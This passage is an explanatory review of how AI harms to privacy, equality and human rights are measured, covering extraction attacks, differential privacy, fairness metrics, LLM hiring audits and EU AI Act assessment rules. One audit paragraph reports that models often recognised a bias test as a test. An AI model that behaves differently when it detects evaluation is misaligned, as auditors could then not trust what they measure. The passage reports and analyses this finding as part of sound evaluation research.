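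Success at membership inference doesn't imply that extraction will work. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 actually were. But an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. Testing a model only once may also miss extractable data, since *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that some email addresses became extractable only well after the model had seen them. An average extraction rate over Wikipedia passages, most of which are not private, is a poor measure of the risk to someone whose phone number the model has memorised.

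### Inferring personal traits

A language model can also work out private facts from what someone writes, without having memorised anything about them. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives location, age, income and sex as examples. In the best-known test, which *SPARC* (2026) describes, Staab and colleagues (2024) asked models to infer eight personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

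A program's accuracy at guessing personal traits, taken alone, overstates the loss of privacy. If 80% of a forum's users are men, a program that always guesses "man" will be right 80% of the time, though its guesses reveal nothing about any particular user. The loss is what an observer learns beyond what they could already have guessed. Even a large loss of this kind would not appear in a count of leaked records, because the trait was inferred rather than leaked.

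### Differential privacy

All these tests depend on particular attacks, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack could learn about one person's data. It is a property of a procedure, such as publishing a statistic or training a model, and it requires adding random noise. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in only one person's data, and for every possible output O:

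P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D₂) = O]

Adding, removing or changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can reveal about that person.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Ted, illustrates this with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is three, so ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure that a person who answered "yes" uses drugs, but with enough answers the noise averages out and the people running the survey can estimate how common drug use is.

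The definition also limits how much an attacker's suspicion can grow. If ε = 1, the odds that someone's data were used can rise by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so a 1% suspicion becomes at most about 2.7%. The same calculation gives these upper limits:

| Suspicion beforehand | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
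| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

Differential privacy with a large ε therefore guarantees very little. Privacy losses also add up across releases, so two releases with ε = 1 can together have an ε of 2. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess such claims.

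Google has trained a whole language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2, with a tiny allowance for failure, and no detected memorisation in a test of about a million samples. Training this way made the model much weaker, roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a non-private Google model of the same size.

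VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each 1,024-token sequence rather than to each person. Someone whose details appear in ten sequences could have an effective ε of 20, which would allow the odds to rise about 485 million-fold. The guarantee would then be almost meaningless for that person, even if the model had memorised nothing about them.

Differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person from general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not she took part in the study. Her own data made almost no difference to the result, so the inference does not count as a privacy loss under differential privacy.

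### What makes a disclosure harmful

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist in confidence, but not with the patient's employer. The theory also helps explain why it was wrong for strangers to use Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, even though many of the photographs were already public. The people in them had not shared them for that purpose.

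Researchers can test whether AI systems follow privacy norms. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would not, and ChatGPT in 57%. Both models are now old. A more lasting problem is that the method requires people to agree on the norms, and they may not have formed any for a new technology. Existing norms can also be bad, such as an expectation that victims of domestic abuse keep quiet about it.

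*Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, sorts harms by their effects on people into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include loss of control over personal data and chilling effects. The typology works well as a checklist for assessors, who might otherwise record only fraud. But its categories overlap, and it doesn't measure how bad each harm is. Attempts to measure severity use court awards and people's willingness to pay for privacy.

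Citron and Solove also argue that courts dismiss too many privacy harms because each one is small or hard to prove. The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses. By five votes to four, the court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the false label, comparing the other files to an insulting letter that is never sent.

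The EU's Court of Justice has been more generous to victims. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can itself count as damage. Victims must still show that they have experienced that fear, so exposure of their data alone is not enough.

The best argument that exposure alone can be a harm is the case of a landlord who secretly films a tenant, watches the video and deletes it. The tenant never finds out and loses nothing, but most people would say the landlord has wronged them. A stolen file that nobody opens creates a risk of harm, and perhaps justified anxiety, but it is harder to say that anyone has intruded on the people in it. An assessor could therefore count people as harmed if someone viewed or used their information, and report the rest as exposed. Few breach reports contain enough detail to do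 this.

### Surveillance, where nothing leaks

Surveillance can reduce privacy even if no data leak. One measure is coverage, or how many people a system watches and how often. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, estimated that US police face recognition networks included about half of American adults. Many were included only because they had applied for a driving licence.

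Another measure is how often a face recognition system misses someone on a watchlist or flags someone who isn't on it. In a 2023 test, the UK's National Physical Laboratory found that the London police's system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist at the setting tested. The system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A stricter setting reduces false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

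As with re-identification, the error rate for facial recognition depends on the denominator. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, from more than 3 million faces scanned and just over 2,000 alerts. That is about one error per 300,000 faces, or one per 200 alerts. Neither rate measures the intrusion on the millions of people who were scanned correctly and ignored. Eliminating the errors would also make the system better at tracking people.

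The main evidence of consequences comes from studies of chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, views fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on the calculation, and a previously rising trend turned downwards. Penney did not find a similar drop for articles on less sensitive subjects, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation. But interest in terrorism also varies with the news, and page views don't show who stopped reading or why.

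Assigning people at random in an experiment makes it easier to identify the cause. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes and reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. Those reminded were less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered surveillance justified. But the study measured what people said they would do after a single reminder, not how they behave under years of monitoring.

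Neither study involved AI surveillance, so their figures can't simply be applied to face recognition. Penney's method also needs a baseline period from before people knew about the surveillance, which may not exist where people have grown up with cameras that recognise them.

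## Measuring discrimination

Discrimination can mean treating someone worse because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. It can also mean applying the same rule to everyone when that rule disadvantages one group without good reason, which they call disparate impact. Researchers test for disparate treatment by changing a person's apparent group, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes. They test for disparate impact by comparing outcomes between groups.

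### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and accepts 300 from group A and 210 from group B. An assessor could describe the difference as:

- a ratio of 0.70 (21% ÷ 30%)
- a gap of 9 percentage points (30% − 21%)
- a shortfall of 90 people, which is how many more the employer would have accepted from group B at group A's rate.

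This shortfall is correct only if the employer could have taken more people. If the employer had only 510 places, equal rates would have meant taking 255 people from each group, and group B's shortfall would have been 45.

US employment regulators have mainly used the ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule comes from guidelines adopted in 1978, and its text is in *Information on impact* (2010) by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination. The employer in the example would have had to accept 30 more people from group B to pass.

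The ratio is much less informative when the numbers are small. If another employer accepts 10 of 100 applicants from group A and 7 of 100 from group B, its ratio is also 0.70. But a gap at least that large would arise about 60% of the time even if selection had nothing to do with group membership. For the larger employer, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000. One more acceptance from group B would raise the smaller employer's ratio to 0.80. Under the guidelines, regulators may disregard differences based on small numbers and look at data from a longer period. They may also act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

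A low ratio doesn't decide a legal case. The employer can defend its screening as job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants can answer that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method with less impact.

The US Justice Department called the guidelines behind the rule unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will start choosing people by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines too, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change to take effect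 in January 2027, the National Law Review reported.

The calculation remains useful whatever happens to the rule. But as the Justice Department's objection suggests, selection rates can differ because qualifications differ, which is a real problem for measurement.

### Adding qualifications and outcomes

Here, an applicant is qualified if they would do the job well. The table shows two possible versions of group B, both with a selection ratio of 0.70.

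| | Group A | Group B, equally qualified | Group B, less often qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Accepted | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Accepted and qualified | 240 | 168 | 168 |
| Qualified but refused | 160 | 232 | 112 |
| Share of qualified applicants refused | 40% | 58% | 40% |
| Share of unqualified applicants accepted | 10% | 7% | 5.8% |
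| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the groups are equally qualified, the system gives qualified people from group B a much lower chance than those from the other group. In the other version, it gives them the same chance in both groups.

A system has equal error rates if it wrongly refuses the same share of qualified applicants in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified ones. It is calibrated if its scores match actual outcomes in each group. For instance, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of doing the job well should do so, whichever group they belong to. For a system that only accepts or refuses, the closest equivalent is that accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified in each group, as they are throughout the table.

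Few employers could fill in such a table, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Lenders have the same problem with the borrowers they refuse. These measures also take existing qualifications as given, even where groups differ in qualifications because of earlier discrimination, such as worse schooling.

### Why the measures conflict

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a scoring system generally can't meet three conditions at once: the scores are calibrated in both groups, the average score of qualified people is the same in both, and so is the average score of unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate (here, the share of applicants who are qualified) or if the system predicts perfectly.

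Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) gives a version for yes-or-no decisions, which follows from an identity:

share of unqualified people accepted = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of accepted people who are qualified, and m is the share of qualified people refused. If v and m are the same in both groups but b differs, the left-hand side must differ too, unless everyone accepted is qualified (v = 1).

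The less qualified version of group B shows why. In both groups, the employer accepts one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Group B has fewer qualified people, so fewer of its unqualified people are accepted, and they come from a larger unqualified pool. An unqualified applicant therefore has a 10% chance of being accepted in group A, but only 5.8% in group B.

The employer could remove that difference by accepting 30 more unqualified people from group B. This would also raise the selection ratio to 0.80, just enough to meet the four-fifths rule. But then only 70% of the people accepted from group B would be qualified, compared with 80% of those from group A, and managers might trust recruits from group B less.

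### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous because of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

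Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were about equally accurate for both races. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Overall, the recorded reoffending rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With rates that far apart, similar accuracy among those rated higher risk made a large difference in error rates hard to avoid.

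The theorem doesn't determine which measure should have priority. The error rate among people who would not reoffend seems more important for a defendant who may be jailed because of a false alarm. Calibration is more useful to a judge deciding what a score means. The base rates are also questionable, because COMPAS's records covered offences known to the police. If officers are more likely to catch Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing.

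### When a system predicts the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that selected patients for extra health care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for how ill they were. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care.

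The program was reasonably well calibrated for cost, but at the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of referred patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the program's predictions only against its target, cost, would have missed the disparity, so an assessor needs to ask what the target stands for before comparing error rates.

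### What recent audits have found

Most audits of language models test for disparate treatment. They adapt an older experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications that were identical except for names typical of different groups. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of such applications and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The comparable figure for human recruiters, from a field experiment at 108 large US companies, was about 1.6 points.

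None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women. The claim that the direction of bias has reversed since 2023 relies on results from a single older model, but the finding that the newer models show no pro-white gap is better supported.

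In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black and white names was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an advantage about as large as any demographic effect, or larger. For lending and triage rankings, the study wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier audit had reported.

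The models often recognised Vohra and Ravikiran's test as a test. They always tied four applications that were identical except for the names, and when asked what the request was for, about 89% of their answers described a fairness or bias test. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by also varying the applicants' quality, the share of answers describing such a test fell to 2%. The rankings in the disguised test showed no clear racial effect either, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain the whole result.

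Random variation in a model's scores also makes discrimination hard to measure. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, repeatedly scored 572 CVs without changing them. With GPT-6 Luna, an average of 30% of the candidates on the usual top-five shortlists were missing from any one run. Adding a name or a demographic label displaced between 24.5% and 50% of them. An auditor who ran each version once could easily mistake noise for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because of the noise. JEV, a specialised model that varied much less, showed measurable demographic effects, but the largest was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

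Audits of lending have mixed results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used real loans from a financial technology company. Among equally risky borrowers, Black borrowers received better interest rates on average than other groups, and women received worse rates than men. The company could reduce these gaps by giving its model each applicant's race and sex, but that would be illegal disparate treatment. The audit had to infer race and sex, and it covered only loan prices, not refusals. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models recommended mortgage rates for applicants who differed only in their stated race, and the gaps between races were generally smaller when the prompt was more detailed.

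These audits don't support a general claim that current models disadvantage Black applicants. They show that an audit of one model with one prompt is weak evidence about other models or prompts, so an employer should test the exact system it uses, several times. Except for the lending company's data, the audits use invented applicants, so they can't establish how many real people were harmed.

### From a rate to an amount of harm

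To turn a rate into an amount of harm, an assessor needs to know how many people the system wrongly refused, what each of them lost, and for how long. In the equally qualified version of the example, the system wrongly refused 232 people from group B. At group A's rate it would have wrongly refused 160, so unequal treatment accounts for the other 72. If each of those 72 people spent six more months out of work as a result, group B lost 432 months of employment, or about $1.3 million in wages at $3,000 a month.

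Small gaps can be important when a model screens many people. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had screened a million Black applicants with the bias that Gao and colleagues measured, about 21,000 of them would have missed a phone screen because of it. Some would have failed at the next stage anyway, so fewer than 21,000 would have missed out on a job.

How long the harm lasts depends partly on whether other employers reject the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Much of this increase may be harmless, because the models became better at agreeing on the stronger applicant.

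But Bone and colleagues also gave the same applicants different names and graduation dates. The share rejected by every post-trained model then ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of bias against older people. Qualifications can't explain this difference, because they were the same in each combination.

These figures would pass the four-fifths rule. At least one model chose 78.3% of the worst-treated group and 87.8% of the best-treated group, a ratio of 0.89. Yet people in the worst-treated group were 78% more likely to be rejected by every model. The ratio of acceptance rates can look reassuring when most people are accepted and the harm falls on the few who are not.

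A ratio can also improve without helping anyone. If the employer in the example accepts 38 fewer people from group A and no more from group B, its ratio rises to 0.80. With 90 fewer, it reaches 1. The employer could also equalise wrongful refusals by turning away 72 more qualified people from group A. Assessors should therefore report the number of people wrongly refused in each group alongside any ratio.

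### What outcome ratios miss

An employer can accept people from different groups at equal rates while mistreating those who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 men and 500 women. The employer accepts 100 men and 200 women from group A, and 200 men and 100 women from group B. It has accepted 30% of each group and 30% of each sex, but only 20% of women from group B, half the rate for women from group A. Checking more combinations would reveal this, but each contains fewer people, so chance differences become more common. Adding up separate totals for race, sex and age would count some people two or three times.

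Discrimination can also degrade people without denying them a job or a loan. In 2015, for example, Google's photo app labelled pictures of two Black people as "gorillas". Researchers call this representational harm, meaning that a system reinforces the low status of a social group. Of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed, 104 concerned this kind of harm. Some measured how closely a model associates certain groups with certain words, but none covered people's interactions with the system.

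Group figures can also hide discrimination against individuals. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 percentage points overall. But it gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, and in about 40% of those it chose the white name. Most of these decisions cancel out in the average, but each would matter to the applicant. Some may reflect sensitivity to any change of name, so 15% is an upper limit on how often race made the difference. The best test for one real person is to resubmit their application many times with names from both groups.

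### Unequal treatment that leaves no one worse off

Suppose a hiring system deletes every application from group B, and all of those applicants would have failed the skills test anyway. None of them missed out on a job because of the deletion, but many people would say the employer had wronged them.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman defends this view in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth, whatever the effects. This also explains why equal outcomes may not be enough to rule out wrongful discrimination. In the 1960s the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the closure by five votes to four, partly because it affected both races. A comparison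 of access to the pools would have shown no inequality, but closing them was plainly insulting to the city's Black residents.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does. On this view, the deleted applications seem wrong because such a system would probably hurt someone eventually, or because it spreads stigma. People also disagree about what is demeaning, so a count of demeaning acts could depend heavily on who counts them. If assessors gave these wrongs the same weight as lost jobs or denied medical care, they might divert effort from people who are suffering more.

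Hellman's view fits the case of the deleted applications better, since the wrong seems to have happened even if the employer scrapped the system the next day and nobody found out. That is a reason to record the wrong, but it doesn't justify inventing a loss. An assessor can list the applicants as people treated unequally, with zero jobs lost, and add distress only if they learned of it and were upset. Some courts award compensation for injured feelings in such cases. The count of people treated unequally can differ widely from the count of losses, though both were large in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where officials used nationality in assessing the risk of fraud.

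## Judging how severe a human rights violation is

Privacy and freedom from discrimination are human rights, and AI systems can violate others too, such as the right to liberty. The most widely used test of how bad a violation is comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously. It has three parts:

- scale, or how grave the harm is
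- scope, or how many people it affects
- irremediability, or how far it is impossible to put the victims back in a situation at least as good as before.

A violation can be severe on one of these grounds alone. A company that can't tackle every problem at once should start with the most severe and any that delay would make impossible to remedy. Likelihood is secondary to severity. Ordinary risk management gives the two equal weight, but under the United Nations guidance on the principles (2012), a low probability does not offset high severity.

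### A wrongful arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a still from a shop's security video. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000.

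The principles on severity are written for companies. If the software's vendor applied them, it would start with scale, meaning how grave the harm is. Thirty hours in custody is a serious loss of liberty, though much less serious than a year in prison. Gravity also depends on the victim. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Her pregnancy made even a short detention dangerous.

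The scope of this one event is Williams and his family. But for the vendor deciding whether to change its product, the relevant scope is everyone whom police might wrongly arrest because of it. Known cases give only a minimum count, because some suspects never learn that face recognition played a part.

The harm to Williams was partly remediable. The authorities could release him, clear his record and compensate him, but nobody could undo his 30 hours in jail or what his daughters saw. The harm would have been harder to repair if he had stayed in jail long enough to lose his job, so a false match is especially urgent when the person is still in custody.

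Suppose the vendor also sells door locks that wrongly shut office workers out for a few minutes, once in every 50 attempts to enter. Its police software leads to one wrongful arrest in every 20,000 searches. The lockouts are 400 times as frequent, but the vendor should fix the police software first because a wrongful arrest is more severe. Likelihood would decide the order only if the two problems were about equally severe.

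The UN test gives a clear ranking when one violation is worse in all three respects. It doesn't settle whether jailing one innocent person for a year is worse than wrongly stopping 10,000 people for five minutes each, because the first is worse in scale and the second in scope. Severity is also relative to the company's other violations. The worst problem at one company might be minor at another, so the two companies' rankings can't be compared.

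### HUDERIA and the EU's impact assessment

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) builds the UN test into a procedure for assessing AI systems. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and its method is not legally binding. There are four stages:

1. The team looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and deployment, and makes a first estimate of the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm. It also considers whether AI is a suitable solution at all, and how much risk it would add to the existing process.
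2. The team consults people whom the system may affect.
3. It assesses each harm in more detail.
4. It plans how to prevent or reduce the harms and how victims can get a remedy.

In the third stage, the team considers both how many people the system harms and what proportion of a group they make up. Ten wrongful arrests in a community of 1,000 affect 1% of its members, while ten in a city of a million affect 0.001%. The team also looks for cumulative effects, including those of other systems with similar functions.

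HUDERIA has no fixed severity scale. Teams may use a matrix, a numerical method or a set of rules, so two teams could both follow HUDERIA correctly and grade the same face recognition system differently.

The EU AI Act makes a similar exercise compulsory for some organisations. Under *Article 27*, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and in what way, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. A police force using face recognition to identify suspects would need an assessment,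 but a private employer using AI to sort CVs generally would not.

Article 27 doesn't include a severity scale either. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* gives public bodies a five-phase procedure. The EU's AI Office also has to produce a questionnaire.

None of this is compulsory yet. The duty was meant to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before that. A police force could therefore use an existing face recognition system for several more years without an assessment under Article 27. The Omnibus also lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their data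 protection assessments.

### A scoring matrix at work

The law professor Alessandro Mantelero has proposed a more definite method, most recently in *The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). For each right, an assessor grades four things from low to very high: the probability of harm, the share of people exposed to it, its gravity, and the effort needed to reverse it. One matrix combines probability and exposure into likelihood, another combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into an overall grade. The number of people affected is therefore part of likelihood, whereas in the UN test it is part of severity.

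This severity matrix has the same structure, but its entries are invented.

| Gravity | Easy to reverse | Some difficulty | Serious difficulty | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| Very high | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

A one-step disagreement about gravity or reversibility can lead assessors to give the same violation any of the top three severity grades. If an assessor considers the gravity of Williams's arrest high and thinks its effects could be reversed only with serious difficulty, its severity is "high". A colleague who considers the effects irreversible would grade it "very high", and one who considers 30 hours in custody only moderately grave would grade it "medium".

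A matrix like this can also undo the UN's order of priorities. Suppose the assessor uses the same grid to combine severity (the rows) with likelihood (the columns, now running from low to very high). Wrongful arrests have high severity and low likelihood, so their overall grade is medium. The office lockouts get the same grade because they have low severity and very high likelihood. If the assessor raised the severity of the lockouts to medium, perhaps because workers lost pay, the lockouts would outrank the arrests.

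This happens because the grid treats severity and likelihood as interchangeable. To follow the UN test, the assessor should sort the harms by severity and use likelihood only to order those with the same severity grade.

### When a rights violation is a "serious incident"

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the Act's definition, which covers four kinds of harm:

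- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD's similar list includes only serious rights violations, but the Act has no such condition. Taken literally, the Act would put a single discriminatory loan refusal in the same category as a death.

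In its draft, the Commission interprets the definition much more narrowly. Providers would have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from particular ethnic backgrounds.

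On this reading, providers would have to report a single death but probably not a single wrongful arrest. Under the UN test, a grave harm to one person can be severe. The Commission limits reporting because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That justifies excluding minor infringements, but a minimum level of gravity would exclude them and still cover the case of an innocent person who spends months in jail.

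The draft's causal test is broader. An AI malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a human made the final decision. The draft covers harm from users' reasonably foreseeable misuse but not from their unexpected misuse. A vendor might blame the police in Williams's case, because the match came with a warning that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. The best reply is that officers' overreliance on a match is foreseeable, so the draft covers the harm.

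Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 10 if someone has died. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm to people's collective interests in several EU countries. A large cross-border rights violation can therefore have a shorter deadline than a death. The shorter deadline reflects the need for a quick response and doesn't imply that the violation is worse.

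The resulting statistics will be a poor basis for comparing deaths with rights violations. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers in sectors with their own equivalent reporting rules would report only rights violations under the AI Act. Many deaths would therefore appear only in other records. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also divides the reports between regulators, with some going to the AI Office.

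The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. In mid-2026 the Commission had still not published its final guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

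### Can rights be quantified?

The AI Act uses the usual definition of risk, a combination of probability and severity. Some legal scholars object that calculating this makes no sense for harm to rights such as dignity or free expression. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) take this objection seriously in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, people may value the same loss differently, and a single system can affect millions of people.

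There is also no common unit for severity. Money may be a suitable measure of damage to property, but not of damage to free expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it could not measure effects on fundamental rights, or at least could not express them in money. Courts sometimes award money for violations, as with the €400 in *Bindl v Commission*, but only for some rights.

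Gasiola and colleagues reply that violations can still be ranked by severity. Courts already do something similar when they decide that one person's data protection outweighs another's freedom to run a business. They suggest that researchers could work out how much weight courts give to each right by observing many such decisions.

The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is too optimistic. Court decisions would only rank violations by severity. A ranking is enough to show that severity can be assessed, but it doesn't provide amounts that could be multiplied by a probability. Court decisions also depend on the facts of each case, so a court might protect privacy over business in one case and do the opposite in the next.

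### Rare but grave violations

The most obvious way to combine probability and severity is to calculate expected harm:

expected harm = sum of (probability × severity) over all possible harms

Gasiola and colleagues argue that multiplying probability by severity can lead regulators to overlook harms that are extremely grave but very unlikely. Suppose one system has a 20% chance of causing a harm of severity 1, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 10,000. Their expected harms are 0.2 and 0.1, so a regulator that acts only on values above 0.15 would ignore the second system.

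Someone who trusted these numbers could reply that the second system really is less dangerous. That reply is weaker if the 10,000 is little more than a guess, as it usually would be for a rights violation, or if rights limit what society may trade off, in which case no such number is appropriate.

The alternative is a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator grades severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for the systems above it. This saves effort, since probabilities are often hard to estimate. But frequent, milder harms may fall below the threshold and get no further attention, even if their combined harm is large. To avoid this, the regulator would have to include the number of people affected in its severity grade, as in the UN test.

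Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. One of their examples is the ban on police use of live face recognition in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. But this example is weak evidence, because an expected-harm calculation could also support the ban. Scanning a crowd intrudes on people's privacy every time, so the probability of that harm is close to 1.

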